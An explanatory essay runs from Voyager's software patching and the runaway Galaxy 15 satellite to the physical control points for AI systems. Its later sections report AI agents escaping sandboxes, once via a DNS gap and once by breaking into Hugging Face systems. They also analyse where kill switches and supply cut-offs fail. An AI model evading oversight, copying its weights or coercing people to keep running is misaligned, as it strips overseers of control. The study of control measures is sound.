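By 2016 the Voyager team had a simulator for only one of the spacecraft's three kinds of computer, the command computer. Because they could test changes only for that computer, the engineers made all but the simplest software changes there. This conflicts with the principle of leaving command code alone, since the same computer decodes the orders from Earth and a mistake there could be the hardest to undo.

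There is also very little room for new code. The command computer has two processors with about four thousand words of memory each, and most functions take up space in both so that one can take over from the other. Over the decades, different programmers used "all kinds of tricks" to fit in their patches. Matsumoto calls the resulting code extremely unstructured and prone to mistakes. The team made space by deleting the routines for the cameras and the planetary encounters, and in places by keeping a function in only one processor, without a spare copy.

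By about 2016, patching Voyager's software had become awkward. The spacecraft was running out of power for its gyroscopes but might still need them to recover from certain faults, so one patch would switch off a heater long enough to run them. This seemingly simple change took up a large piece of memory because the original programmers had never imagined that anyone would alter that part of the code.

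Many of the people who designed and built the Voyagers have died. The team shrank from about 50 people in 1990 to about 12 in 2016. Younger programmers are hard to recruit for a job that involves assembly language, which spells out a processor's individual instructions, and another language that exists only on Voyager. The team keeps former members informed and stays on good terms with the retired ones so that it can still ask them questions. It has also built and checked nearly 200 command files for possible emergencies. These files preserve some of what the experts knew in a form their successors can send to the spacecraft.

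Curiosity's team faced the same difficulty within a few years of the landing. Many of the engineers who had completed the rover's early updates in less than a year moved to other projects. When the software team proposed R13 in 2016, it expected to lose much of its remaining expertise to Perseverance by the end of that year. It wanted to start while experienced people could still train others, and it designed part of the update to help less experienced engineers write patches safely. That seems a sensible use of departing experts, though the update took so long that most of its developers had to come from elsewhere.

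An update channel can correct almost anything in a craft's software, but one misplaced patch can end the mission. The risk depends a good deal on whether operators know what is already in the craft's memory. The Voyager team added a routine to Voyager 2 that sends the contents of all three of its computers to Earth once a year. It transmits at only 40 bits per second, slow enough for a single 34-metre antenna to receive until the end of the mission. In 2016 the team hoped to add the same routine to Voyager 1 if it could find enough free memory.

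## Satellites that keep running after control is lost

On 5 April 2010 a television satellite called Galaxy 15 stopped taking commands from the ground, but nearly everything else kept working. Its solar panels followed the Sun, its antennas faced Earth, and it went on transmitting as it drifted past other companies' satellites. Its owner, Intelsat, regained control almost nine months later, after the battery ran flat.

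Galaxy 15 was in one of the busiest orbits around Earth, where a satellite that nobody can switch off is a problem for the operators of other satellites there. Voyager 2 has also gone for months without commands, but no other spacecraft are near it.

### An open microphone

A geostationary satellite orbits about 35,800 kilometres above the equator once a day, so it appears fixed in the sky and a ground dish can stay pointed at it. Earth's slightly uneven gravity pulls each satellite east or west of its assigned position, so operators regularly command small corrections. Without them, Galaxy 15 drifted east from its position at 133 degrees west.

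The manufacturer, Orbital Sciences, at first blamed a solar storm. Weeden (2011), in *A Summary of the Galaxy 15 Incident*, told a UN committee that the cause was an electrostatic discharge, a spark from electric charge that builds up on a satellite. An Intelsat vice president, quoted in Next TV's *Intelsat Regains Control Of Galaxy 15 'Zombie' Satellite*, said the problem was in the firmware of the telemetry and command equipment. The two accounts are compatible, since a spark can leave a program stuck in a state it cannot leave on its own.

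Intelsat moved its customers to another satellite and stopped sending signals to Galaxy 15, but the satellite could still transmit. It had 24 transponders in the C band, a range of frequencies that many television satellites share. A transponder receives a signal from the ground, shifts it to another frequency and sends it back down. Galaxy 15 could therefore pick up a signal meant for a neighbouring satellite and rebroadcast it, which Weeden calls an "open microphone". Dishes on the ground would then receive two copies that interfered with each other.

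In the first four weeks, Intelsat sent the satellite between 150,000 and 200,000 commands, with no result. On 3 May it transmitted a short series of strong pulses, hoping to overload the power system and shut down the transponders, but this also failed. Neighbouring operators had worried that such an attempt might damage the hardware and make the satellite impossible to recover.

### Keeping out of its way

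The other operators now had to arrange their own satellites and antennas around Galaxy 15. The first close pass, on 31 May and 1 June, was with AMC-11, which belonged to the company SES and carried American cable channels. The two came within 0.2 degrees of each other, which at that height is about 150 kilometres. A collision was unlikely, but 150 kilometres is very close for a radio beam. The width of a dish's beam in degrees is roughly

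$$\theta \approx 70\,\frac{\lambda}{D},$$

where $\lambda$ is the wavelength and $D$ the diameter of the dish. Signals going up to a C-band satellite have a wavelength of about 5 centimetres. A 3-metre dish therefore sends out a beam about 1.2 degrees wide, and if it points at one satellite it also hits another 0.2 degrees away. The beam of an 11-metre dish is only 0.3 degrees wide, or 0.16 degrees to either side of its centre, so most of its power misses the second satellite.

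Operators switched to larger dishes where they could. Some aimed their dishes slightly to one side, so that Galaxy 15 was in a direction where the dish transmits almost nothing. They also made their own satellites more sensitive and then transmitted with less power. SES moved AMC-11 to keep it away from Galaxy 15 and had another satellite follow Galaxy 15 as a backup.

Weeden counts 15 manoeuvres by other satellites between May and December. The competing companies that planned them had to tell one another where their satellites were and what they were about to do.

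Galaxy 15 passed more than a dozen working C-band satellites, and their operators reported no significant disruption (Clark 2010, *Engineers back in contact with Galaxy 15*). However, Weeden records one brief outage on 6 December, when Galaxy 15 interfered with SES-1, which was relaying satellite data to the US National Weather Service. For the rest of that pass, SES sent the data up from Hawaii, because Galaxy 15 could not receive signals from there.

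Operators avoided interference largely because Galaxy 15 was predictable. Gravity determined its drift, and it transmitted only what it received, so they could work out weeks ahead which signals were at risk. They could not have planned this way for a satellite that changed its course or its frequencies.

### Why a flat battery brought it back

Galaxy 15's command unit had locked up, and clearing the fault required cutting the unit's power. But an order to cut the power would have had to go through the command unit. The fault persisted because the healthy parts of the satellite kept the unit powered. The panels supplied electricity, the control system kept them facing the Sun, and the battery filled any gap.

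Engineers expected one of these parts to give out eventually. As they had foreseen, the sequence ran like this:

1. Small outside forces, such as the pressure of sunlight, keep twisting a satellite. Reaction wheels inside it take up the twist by spinning faster.
2. Thrusters normally slow the wheels down again. Without this, the wheels approach their top speed and can take up no more.
3. In mid-December the satellite lost its lock on Earth and began to turn, which took the solar panels off the Sun.
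4. The battery carried the load until 23 December, when it was empty. The command unit lost power.
5. When power returned, presumably as the turning panels caught some sunlight, the unit started afresh and accepted commands.

Intelsat's *Galaxy 15 Status Update* says the unit reset "as it was designed to do". Engineers put the satellite into safe mode, which ended the interference.

They had expected all this in August. If the outside forces produce an average torque $\tau$ and the wheels can store an angular momentum $H$, the wheels fill up after a time

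$$t = \frac{H}{\tau}.$$

The engineers could not measure $\tau$ because they had no telemetry. As with Voyager's plutonium, they could be fairly certain that the end would come without knowing when. From 5 April to the end of August is 148 days, but the satellite held its lock for about 254. On this simple model, overestimating the torque by 70 percent would explain the difference. Intelsat revised its forecast and later stopped publishing a timetable.

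An eclipse can also cut a satellite's power. A geostationary satellite enters Earth's shadow once a day for about six weeks around each equinox. The longest eclipse lasts as long as the satellite takes to cross the shadow. With an Earth radius of 6,378 kilometres and an orbital radius of 42,164, that is about

$$\frac{2\arcsin(6378/42164)}{360^\circ} \times 1436 \text{ minutes} \approx 69 \text{ minutes.}$$

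Galaxy 15's battery was meant to power it through an hour of darkness, and it worked, so the satellite must have gone through the eclipses of autumn 2010 without resetting. If the battery had been dead, the first full eclipse would have switched everything off, and Intelsat might have regained control of the satellite in September.

A satellite in low orbit circles Earth about 15 times a day and usually passes through Earth's shadow each time. If its battery is dead but its solar panels work, it can lose power in the shadow and restart in sunlight, which clears some faults. A short-circuited battery drains whatever the panels produce, but if the short later burns through, the panels can power the electronics directly in sunlight. A satellite presumed dead may then start transmitting again. Transit 5B-5, a solar-powered navigation satellite launched in December 1964, is one of the oldest known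 to have come back after a long silence, though nobody can control it.

### The second failure

Galaxy 15 returned to full normal service 18 months after the failure, according to Seradata's *Galaxy 15 payload shuts itself down* (2022). Engineers loaded new software so that they could reach the satellite's spare command unit if the first locked up again. In 2010 they had no way to switch to the spare. A command-loss timer like Cassini's would have tried it automatically.

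On 10 August 2022, nearly 17 years into a planned 15-year life, the satellite lost contact with Intelsat again. Intelsat regained command on the 14th and lost it the next day. The panels and transponders were working normally, as in 2010. This time, though, Intelsat could tell the US regulator, in a filing quoted in Data Center Dynamics' *Intelsat loses control of broadcast satellite after geomagnetic storm*, that the payload would shut off automatically if the satellite received no command by 31 August.

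The payload stopped transmitting that day. Intelsat announced that it had "muted" the payload, but Seradata points out that the satellite was known to do this automatically. In 2010 the transponders stayed on for more than eight months without a command, so Intelsat probably added the muting timer after it recovered the satellite.

The satellite kept drifting, and Via Satellite (2022) reported that Intelsat was coordinating the satellite's passes with other operators to avoid a collision, though the company called the risk minimal. The timer had stopped the interference without cutting off the satellite's power or receiver, and there was still a remote chance of another recovery.

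### Rules that require an off switch

Governments had required satellites to have an off switch long before 2010. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates radio use, sets the worldwide rule in its Radio Regulations. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses commercial satellites, has its own rules.

| Rule | Satellites it covers | What it requires |
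|---|---|---|
| ITU Radio Regulations, No. 22.1 | All | Devices that stop transmissions immediately on command |
| FCC general rule | Those the FCC licenses under its commercial satellite rules | Devices that ensure a definite stop, such as battery life, a timer or a ground command |
| FCC amateur rule | US amateur satellites | The ability to stop on command whenever the FCC orders it |
| FCC frequency-sharing rules | Certain data satellites that share frequencies with government weather satellites | An automatic stop after 72 hours without a reset signal, and an instant stop on command |

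The ITU rule, as worded in ITU's *Space services*, requires devices for the "immediate cessation of their radio emissions by telecommand". A command can stop the emissions quickly, but only if the satellite can still receive it and carry it out. In a January 2003 circular, the ITU warned that the designers of some satellites might not be including the required devices. Galaxy 15 shows that even a satellite with such a device can lose it to the same fault that makes people want to use it.

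The International Amateur Radio Union's guidance for amateur satellites comes closer to this problem. It recommends that the equipment for switching off a transmitter "function independently of all other systems" (IARU (2019)). Its main argument is that operators who suffer interference want the other transmitter switched off quickly, so they should accept a duty to do the same with their own. The binding US rule, in eCFR's *Space station*, requires the command to work but sets no standard for its independence from other systems.

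The FCC's general rule doesn't require a ground command to stop a satellite's transmissions. FindLaw's *Cessation of emissions* reprints the older version, which lists "battery life, timing devices, ground command, etc." as acceptable means. A timer can stop transmissions without the uplink, as Galaxy 15's did in 2022, but relying on battery life works only if nothing recharges the battery.

On 22 July 2026 the FCC adopted an order that replaces its whole set of satellite rules, known as Part 25, with a new Part 100. A later public notice will set the date Part 100 takes effect. The order, *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (2026), keeps the rule on stopping transmissions almost word for word and extends it to stations on the ground. It also requires an operator whose licence has ended to keep control of the satellite until it has left orbit.

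The 72-hour rule is the strictest of the four, and the satellite must verify a reset signal before the signal can reset the timer. STEREO's hardware timer is almost exactly as long, but the timer under this rule only has to stop the transmitter. If it goes off by mistake, customers lose service until the operator gets a command through.

### Draining what is left

A satellite that has stopped responding may still explode years later if it has leftover propellant or a charged battery, scattering fragments through the orbit. Passivation means removing that stored energy at the end of a satellite's life. The new FCC rules require operators to do this by venting propellant, discharging batteries, relieving pressure vessels or taking other suitable measures.

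They also have to clear the orbit. A geostationary satellite is too high for air to slow it down, so operators push it into a higher orbit that working satellites don't use. Its lowest point there must be at an altitude of at least

$$36{,}021 \text{ km} + 1000\, C_R\,\frac{A}{m},$$

where $A/m$ is the satellite's area in square metres divided by its mass in kilograms, and $C_R$ measures how strongly sunlight pushes on it. Sunlight gradually stretches the orbit of a large, light craft, so a craft like that needs a wider margin. For a satellite of 2,000 kilograms with an area of 60 square metres and a $C_R$ of 1.3, the second term is 39 kilometres. Its orbit must then stay about 270 kilometres above the geostationary one.

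Satellites below 2,000 kilometres that will burn up in an uncontrolled fall must come down as soon as practicable, and no later than five years after their mission ends. The Federal Register (2024) announced this rule, which took effect in September 2024, and it remains in Part 100. The mission ends when a satellite can no longer avoid collisions or, if it never could, when its main task is complete.

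These duties have exceptions for satellites that break down. The new order excuses an operator from the five-year limit in a "catastrophic failure of satellite components", and from passivation if technical failures beyond its control prevent it. Such exceptions are hard to avoid, since an operator can't vent the tanks of a dead satellite, whatever the penalty. But they mean that the rules guarantee least in a case like Galaxy 15's. Before launch, an operator can choose an orbit low enough for air drag to bring the satellite down within five years, even if it no longer responds to commands, but there is no comparable option in geostationary orbit.

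The FCC may not learn how often operators passivate their satellites, either. NASA asked it to collect data on passivation in the safety reports that many operators must now file twice a year. The FCC decided not to ask for more data for now, because of the burden, but is seeking further comment.

### A craft that recovers from everything

Galaxy 15 recovered because its designers had made sure it would restart after losing all power. The same ability makes passivation harder. If operators drain a satellite's battery but leave the solar panels connected, sunlight will recharge the battery. The computer then restarts, detects what looks like the aftermath of a fault, and enters safe mode, in which it keeps the transmitter on and waits for commands.

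To keep a satellite off, designers have to make at least one shutdown step irreversible. They can fit a relay that disconnects the solar panels and that no command can close again, or a small explosive charge that cuts the cable. Operators would disconnect the panels last, after moving the satellite, venting the propellant and discharging the battery, because those steps need power and telemetry. They can't get telemetry confirming that the disconnection worked, so they can only listen for any further signal from the satellite.

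A device like this can also end a healthy mission. A software error or a wrongly addressed command might trigger it, and so might an intruder, who would need only one order to destroy the satellite. JPL's fault-protection rules call for two independent detections before a drastic automatic response, and designers could demand two separate conditions here as well. But this makes the device less reliable when people do want it to work. Suppose each condition has a chance $q$ of occurring falsely and a chance $f$ of failing when needed, all independently. With two conditions, the chances become

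$$q^2 \quad\text{and}\quad 2f - f^2.$$

If $q$ is one in a thousand and $f$ is one in a hundred, the chance of false triggering drops to one in a million, while the chance of failing to trigger rises from 1 percent to almost 2 percent. That trade-off is good for a young satellite with years of service ahead, but less attractive for an old one in a crowded orbit.

Operators could keep the device disarmed until the satellite is near the end of its life, when triggering it by mistake would do little harm. But arming it requires a command, so operators could not arm it after losing control of the satellite. Galaxy 15 first failed after four and a half years, before operators would have armed such a device.

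A timer could shut down a satellite without a command from the ground. If Galaxy 15 had carried one in 2010 that permanently disconnected its solar panels after three weeks without contact, the other operators would have avoided almost all of their 15 manoeuvres, but the timer would also have destroyed a satellite that went on to work for more than ten more years. A timer that switched off only the transponders would have prevented the interference just as well, and Intelsat could have switched them back on in December.

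## Electricity, chips and repair: the physical supplies of AI systems

A large AI model runs in a data centre, a building full of processors that somebody owns, staffs and pays to power. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs, the kind of processor most AI systems use. Meta's report on the model, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), reports that when that many GPUs start or stop work together, the site's power consumption can change instantly by tens of megawatts, which can strain the grid. Ten megawatts is about 20,000 times the power a Voyager spacecraft's generators produced at launch.

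AI systems therefore depend on many supplies. A supply is a good control point only if someone can quickly withhold it from one system without cutting off others, and that system has no substitute. The table gives a rough judgement of each supply.

| Supply | Who can withhold it | How fast that works | How precisely | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | The site's owner; the power company | Seconds at the owner's switches; perhaps days from outside | One hall or building; from outside, perhaps a district | Batteries, generators, other sites |
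| Cooling | The site's owner | Probably minutes | One hall or building | Running the processors more slowly |
| Processors | Companies that rent them out; chipmakers and governments that control sales | Seconds for a rented machine; years for sales | One customer; for export rules, a whole country | Chips already installed, other suppliers |
| Network links | The site's owner; telecom companies | Seconds to hours | One machine or building | Other cables, satellite links |
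| Spare parts | Manufacturers; the site's owner | Months to decades | One customer | Stored spares, parts from other machines |
| Maintenance staff | Their employer; the staff themselves | Days to years | One site | Other workers, and perhaps robots later |

Cutting the electricity at the owner's own switches is the best way to stop an AI system through its physical supplies. A power company is less able to do so, because many data centres have batteries and generators that keep them running when outside power is interrupted. Cutting the cooling also stops the system, but more slowly and with some risk to the hardware. Meta found that training speed varied by 1–2 percent with the time of day, because GPUs adjust their speed to the midday heat. Without cooling, they would slow down much more and then switch themselves off.

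Disconnecting a cluster from outside networks leaves the model running but stops it from acting on anything outside. That may be enough, although anyone controlling the machines remotely also loses access. Meta's largest clusters spread over several buildings, and *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that keeps each complete copy of the model within one building or part of one. Cutting the cables between buildings would stop the copies from training together, but each building would still have what it needs to run a copy.

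The main weakness of all these control points is that they apply to a place or a customer, while a model can be in several places. Anyone with enough compute and a copy of the trained model's weights (the numbers that make it up) can run it, so switching off one building does not stop a copy in another.

### Stopping a job within 35 seconds

The owner of a data centre can stop one AI system by denying it processor time, which is faster than cutting the power and leaves everything else in the building running.

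OpenAI built a central system called Control Room for this. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out the safeguards around it, and OpenAI's *Control Room* says that the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) describes the sequence:

1. A monitoring model examines the reasoning and actions of the model at work.
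2. If it detects a problem, it raises an alert or pauses the job, depending on the risk. To stop a job, it sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
3. The next time the job asks for output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
4. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses.

The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from step 3. The software reuses the results of recent permission checks for a short time, so a job can continue after Control Room has withdrawn its permission. OpenAI is trying to remove the delay.

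The check sits in the shared software that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to write a stop function into a program. If Control Room breaks down, is switched off or is tampered with, the software refuses all the jobs it covers until the service returns. Voyager's engineers made the opposite choice and designed their craft to carry on when commands stop arriving. OpenAI can accept stoppages because a halted research job loses some time but can usually start again.

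A shutdown can take effect within 35 seconds of the decision to stop, but that decision can take much longer. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent training on search tasks found a gap in the settings of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that monitoring caught this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The job ran for two and a half hours before anyone stopped it. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that an automatic shutdown should have ended the job but failed.

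With a working 35-second stop, and a reviewer who decided at once, the agent would still have had up to 19 minutes. An automatic pause would save the reviewer's three minutes but none of the first 15. Even the last 35 seconds can matter when many agents work together. OpenAI has put 10,000 agents on a single mathematics problem. If each wrote 50 words a second, which is only an illustrative figure, they would produce

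$$10{,}000 \times 50 \times 35 = 17.5 \text{ million words}$$

between the order and the halt.

Control Room covers all of OpenAI's research jobs on its most advanced models, and the company was extending it to other research in November. OpenAI's public services have separate means of withdrawing a model. Neither Control Room nor these other means could stop a copy running on somebody else's computers. This matters because in July 2026 an OpenAI research model got around the controls meant to keep it off the internet and broke into systems belonging to another company, Hugging Face. As far as OpenAI has reported, the model did not move its own weights. If it had, OpenAI would have needed Hugging Face, or whoever owned the machines, to shut the copy down.

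### When nobody knows where it is running

By August 2026, US lawmakers were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). Switching off a known building is the easier part of the problem. In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to work out who or what was responsible, because advisers can hardly choose which building to switch off until they know that.

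Vermeer (2025), in the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers the extreme case of an AI that has spread or is about to spread around the world and threatens a catastrophe. The paper examines three actions the United States might take at short notice without waiting for other countries.

One option is to explode nuclear weapons in space. The electromagnetic pulse from each would induce high voltages in wires on the ground, about 500 volts in a one-centimetre wire where the pulse is strongest. But a building with metal siding and no windows reduces the field to a tenth of its strength, and large computing facilities may be among the better-shielded buildings. The pulse would probably do more harm to the electricity grid, which people also depend on.

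The area at more than three-quarters of full strength is only about 100,000 square kilometres for each explosion. To cover a tenth of the world's land would take

$$\frac{0.1 \times 150{,}000{,}000}{100{,}000} = 150$$

explosions, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover. Other nuclear powers might take this for the start of a war and fire back.

Another option is to shut down the internet, but engineers built it to survive damage. Nine of the 12 organisations that run the root servers, which sit at the top of DNS, have their headquarters in the United States, and the other three are in friendly countries, so closing the root servers might be feasible. Most name lookups would fail after about a day, when the stored copies expired, but an AI could use numerical addresses directly. Governments could also target the companies that carry traffic between networks, but most of those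 are probably outside the United States. Physically disconnecting everything would mean sending people to hundreds of sites to unplug cables. Disabling the 10 or 20 largest exchange points and some groups of undersea cables would disrupt most traffic, though some would take other routes.

Any of these shutdowns would at best contain the AI. People would then have to remove it from the machines it was already on, and coordinate that work without the internet. Hospitals, banks, traffic systems and power companies would also have no internet during this time.

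The remaining option is to release other AI programs. One type would copy itself widely and use up the processors that the rogue AI needs. Another would hunt the rogue AI and delete it. Vermeer thinks these are more likely to work than the pulse or the shutdown, but calls them highly speculative. Tight restrictions on a hunter might make it lose, but giving it enough independence to win might let it escape control too. The hunter would have an advantage in compute, since governments could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI would have to steal its processors.

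The pulse and the shutdown are poor control points because they withhold a supply from everybody. Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, but notes that where people can identify specific targets, cutting the power to a group of data centres or a region would probably be better. The value of a local power cut therefore depends on having records, before the emergency, of where large numbers of processors are and who is using them.

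### Waiting for the processors to fail

If people couldn't cut the power to an AI cluster but could refuse to replace its broken parts, the cluster would run down somewhat as Voyager does. Meta's figures for Llama 3 allow a rough estimate of how fast.

During 54 days of training, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times. Meta put 58.7 percent of these down to GPU problems, which is about 246. With 16,384 GPUs, that makes a yearly rate of

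$$\frac{246}{16{,}384} \times \frac{365}{54} \approx 10 \text{ percent.}$$

*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) quotes two narrower categories from the same data, GPU failures at 30.1 percent of interruptions and failures of the GPUs' memory at 17.2 percent. Counting only those gives about 8 percent a year. Take 9 percent as a round figure in between. If processors fail at that steady rate and nobody replaces any, the time until half remain is

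$$t = \frac{\ln 2}{0.09} \approx 7.7 \text{ years.}$$

The weak point in this estimate is that an interruption doesn't always mean a dead processor, since many GPUs work again after a restart. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, detected 38,236 explicit failures in three months on 9,600 GPUs. If each failure had destroyed a GPU, the company would have had to replace the whole cluster about four times. The system still did useful work 97 percent of the time.

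Newer data from Meta point to a longer life. Salpekar and colleagues recorded 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers in a repeated training job on about 32,000 GPUs. Of the 678 interruptions they list, 214 came from the GPUs or their memory. If each server holds eight GPUs, as is usual, the yearly rate is

$$\frac{2.3}{1000} \times \frac{214}{678} \times \frac{365}{8} \approx 3.3 \text{ percent,}$$

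and half the GPUs would remain after 21 years. Part of the improvement comes from maintenance, though. Meta fixed particular kinds of failure and aggressively took misbehaving GPUs out of use. Salpekar and colleagues also estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 18 minutes, almost three times as many for its size. If the GPUs' share of those failures were the same, the rate would be back at about 9 percent.

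*ReviveMoE* (2026) cites worse figures from IBM, whose AI clusters had hardware failure rates of 2–5 percent a month, with many of the faults needing repair by the manufacturer. These rates probably refer to servers, which contain many parts besides GPUs. Without repairs, half of those servers would fail within 14 months at the higher rate, or just under three years at the lower one.

Even the fastest of these rates is far too slow for an emergency. A cluster that has lost half its processors can still run a large model, because running a model takes much less compute than training it. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each they fill 810 gigabytes, which fits into the memory of 11 of Meta's 80-gigabyte GPUs, so two servers with 16 GPUs in total could run a copy. A cluster of 16,384 GPUs would have to halve ten times to shrink to 16, which would take 77 years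 at 7.7 years per halving. The real time would be shorter, because old hardware wears out faster and the pumps, power supplies and network switches would fail too. But even at IBM's worst rate, ten halvings would take 11 years.

Training is more sensitive to a lack of spares, at least when it is organised in the older way. If one GPU fails, all the others have to stop and restart from the last saved state with a replacement. If each of Meta's 246 GPU problems had permanently removed a processor, a reserve of 100 would have lasted about three weeks. Somebody would then have had to reorganise the job for fewer processors before it could continue. In the newer design that Salpekar and colleagues describe, the part containing the failed GPU drops out and the rest keep training, which makes spare parts a weaker control point. They developed the design to save time, and at 100,000 GPUs it raises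 the share of useful training time from 44 to 80 percent.

People are becoming less necessary for routine repairs as well. Meta's staff had to intervene significantly only three times in the 54 days of Llama 3 training. Some of the remaining repair work is hard to automate. In the later job, 37 interruptions came from calculations that went wrong without an obvious fault. Engineers traced them to seven machines, and finding the cause took several hours to several days. An unattended cluster might therefore produce bad results well before it stopped.

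Physical repair still depends on outsiders. *SIGMA* (2025), which describes a platform with about 2,000 AI processors, reports that repair time depended mainly on the processor supplier's servicing schedule. The operators automated their own part of the work and could then return a machine to service in about five hours, provided a replacement was ready. If the supplier refused to service the machines, such a cluster could shrink or fail to grow over a few years.

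### Computing in orbit

Companies have proposed putting AI data centres in orbit, where solar panels could power them. Such a satellite would be the closest AI equivalent to the space probes, because nobody could visit it and it would need no fuel to keep computing.

The control points that work best on the ground would disappear. There is no grid connection to cut, and nobody can walk up to the machine and unplug it. People couldn't withhold cooling either. In space the processors lose their heat through panels that radiate it away, and a flat panel at temperature $T$ radiates from its two sides

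$$2\,\varepsilon\,\sigma\,T^4$$

watts per square metre, where $\sigma$ is a physical constant, $5.67 \times 10^{-8}$, and $\varepsilon$ measures how well the surface radiates. At 27 °C and with $\varepsilon$ at 0.9, this is about 830 watts, so a megawatt of processors needs some 1,200 square metres of panel, ignoring the heat that arrives from the Sun and Earth. That is a serious expense for the designer. Once the panel is up there, it works whether or not anyone on Earth approves.

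The radio link would become the most important control point. Operators could use the uplink to order the processors off, provided that the satellite still responded to commands, or they could close the ground stations. An AI in orbit could keep running without contact, as the Voyager probes can, but it could affect people on Earth only through its communications. Closing the ground stations would be effective if there were two or three of them under one owner, but much less effective if the satellite could pass data by laser to other satellites or serve thousands of small dishes belonging to customers in many countries.

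The off switch that the ITU requires would stop a satellite's transmissions, which would isolate the AI but leave its processors running. The switch could also fail, as Galaxy 15's did. A satellite that doesn't respond to the order to stop transmitting would be harder to deal with than a data centre that doesn't respond to a shutdown command, because someone can still cut the data centre's power at the breaker.

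An orbital data centre would be limited by its need for propellant, the ageing of its hardware and its dependence on launches, but these limits would act slowly. Without propellant, a satellite in low orbit may still stay up for years. If 9 percent of its processors failed each year, 64 percent would still work after five years, and at 3.3 percent a year about 85 percent would. These failure rates come from air-conditioned buildings with technicians, and radiation would probably raise them. Launch companies, and the governments that license them, could refuse to carry replacements. The system would then be unable to grow and would gradually lose capacity, as a data centre on the ground would without spare parts, but far fewer suppliers would have to agree to the refusal.

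### Could AI do without people altogether?

All these control points depend on people running the mines, factories and power stations. Self-sufficient AI means AI and machines that could together maintain and expand themselves without human labour. If every human died, the power plants would keep running and the factories would keep making new chips. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, and Timothy B. Lee, who writes about technology at Understanding AI, debate when AI might become self-sufficient.

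Cotra thinks it will more likely than not happen within ten years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years. He gives it less than a 10 percent chance of happening within 20 years and a 10 or 20 percent chance of never happening.

Cotra and Lee's disagreement is partly about why humanoid robots aren't very useful yet. Cotra thinks the main reason is that the software controlling them isn't good enough, so better AI could make existing bodies much more useful. Lee doubts that the bodies are good enough. A human hand has many touch sensors and moves very precisely, and picking something up without crushing it is harder for a robot than dancing. Clara Collier, who led the discussion, mentioned an argument by the roboticist Rodney Brooks that engineers don't yet have the sensors to record what a hand feels, data that a robot would need for training. Others reply that robots could use different senses,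 as self-driving cars use lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Lee grants that clumsy hands might be tolerable if the robots were cheap and reliable, since people could redesign machines with bigger knobs.

Lee puts more weight on repair. A human body can work for decades, but a robot whose elbow motor wears out in a week is useless for most jobs, however well it moves. The number of robots that an economy can keep at work is roughly the number it builds or repairs each year multiplied by how long each one lasts. To keep a million at work, it would need

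$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{1/52} = 52 \text{ million}$$

repairs or replacements a year if each lasts a week, but only 100,000 if each lasts ten years. A tenfold improvement in durability is worth as much as a tenfold increase in production.

Scale is the other large disagreement. Cotra suggests that once good robots exist and production doubles every year, forecasters should extend the trend. Start from 10,000 a year, a figure she uses for present production, and assume that none break. The total after $n$ years is then

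$$10{,}000 \times (2^n - 1).$$

The growth curve passes one million robots in the seventh year, 100 million in the 14th and a billion in the 17th. Cotra speaks of needing millions of bodies, while Lee speaks of 100 million or a billion and expects reaching that number to take 10 to 20 years from the first good prototype. The curve can support either forecast, depending on how many robots an AI economy needs and whether today's models count as its start.

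Lee's evidence for his slower view comes mostly from other robots. Six years before the debate, he reported on Starship's sidewalk delivery robots, which worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots still aren't everywhere, and he suspects that maintenance costs and thin profits are the reason. Waymo's self-driving software took years to get from handling 99 percent of situations to being reliable enough. These cases are reasonable evidence that physical products take a long time to develop and spread, but weaker evidence about a period in which AI does much of the engineering, as Cotra expects.

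Lee also asks what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but their machines and textbooks remained. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of specialists know things that nobody has written down, such as the settings that keep one particular machine from going wrong. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on those tasks because automating them is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could relearn the rest from textbooks and experiments. The profit motive seems strongest for making chips, where demand already strains TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. It's less obvious for the thousands of ordinary components further up the supply chain. For those, Cotra relies on general-purpose robots that can take on unfamiliar work.

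Cotra also doesn't want to assume that robots are the only route. A very intelligent AI might direct laboratory research towards small, self-replicating, partly biological machines, and do without much of today's industrial economy. Lee accepts that enough smart AI would probably find some route, but thinks it could take decades. Little evidence exists to settle this part of the disagreement, and much of Cotra's shorter forecast may depend on it.

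An AI could escape much of people's control before it was self-sufficient. Cotra describes a weaker milestone in which a small number of unskilled people do the remaining physical work, wearing cameras and earpieces so that the AI can direct them. Lee agrees that this could be technically possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, though he hopes people wouldn't tolerate it. He rejects Cotra's figure of a thousand people and thinks the total would be in the tens of millions, because somebody has to be at the mine in Chile and somebody else has to crawl under a building to connect a cable.

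The number of maintenance workers an AI needs affects how easily people could control it by refusing to work. An AI that needs tens of millions of them depends on the cooperation of a large part of society. If it needs only a thousand, it could perhaps pay or threaten enough people to keep running even if everybody else refused. Cotra guesses that today's AI needs tens of millions. She would like somebody to work out the real figure across the whole chain of production and track it each year.

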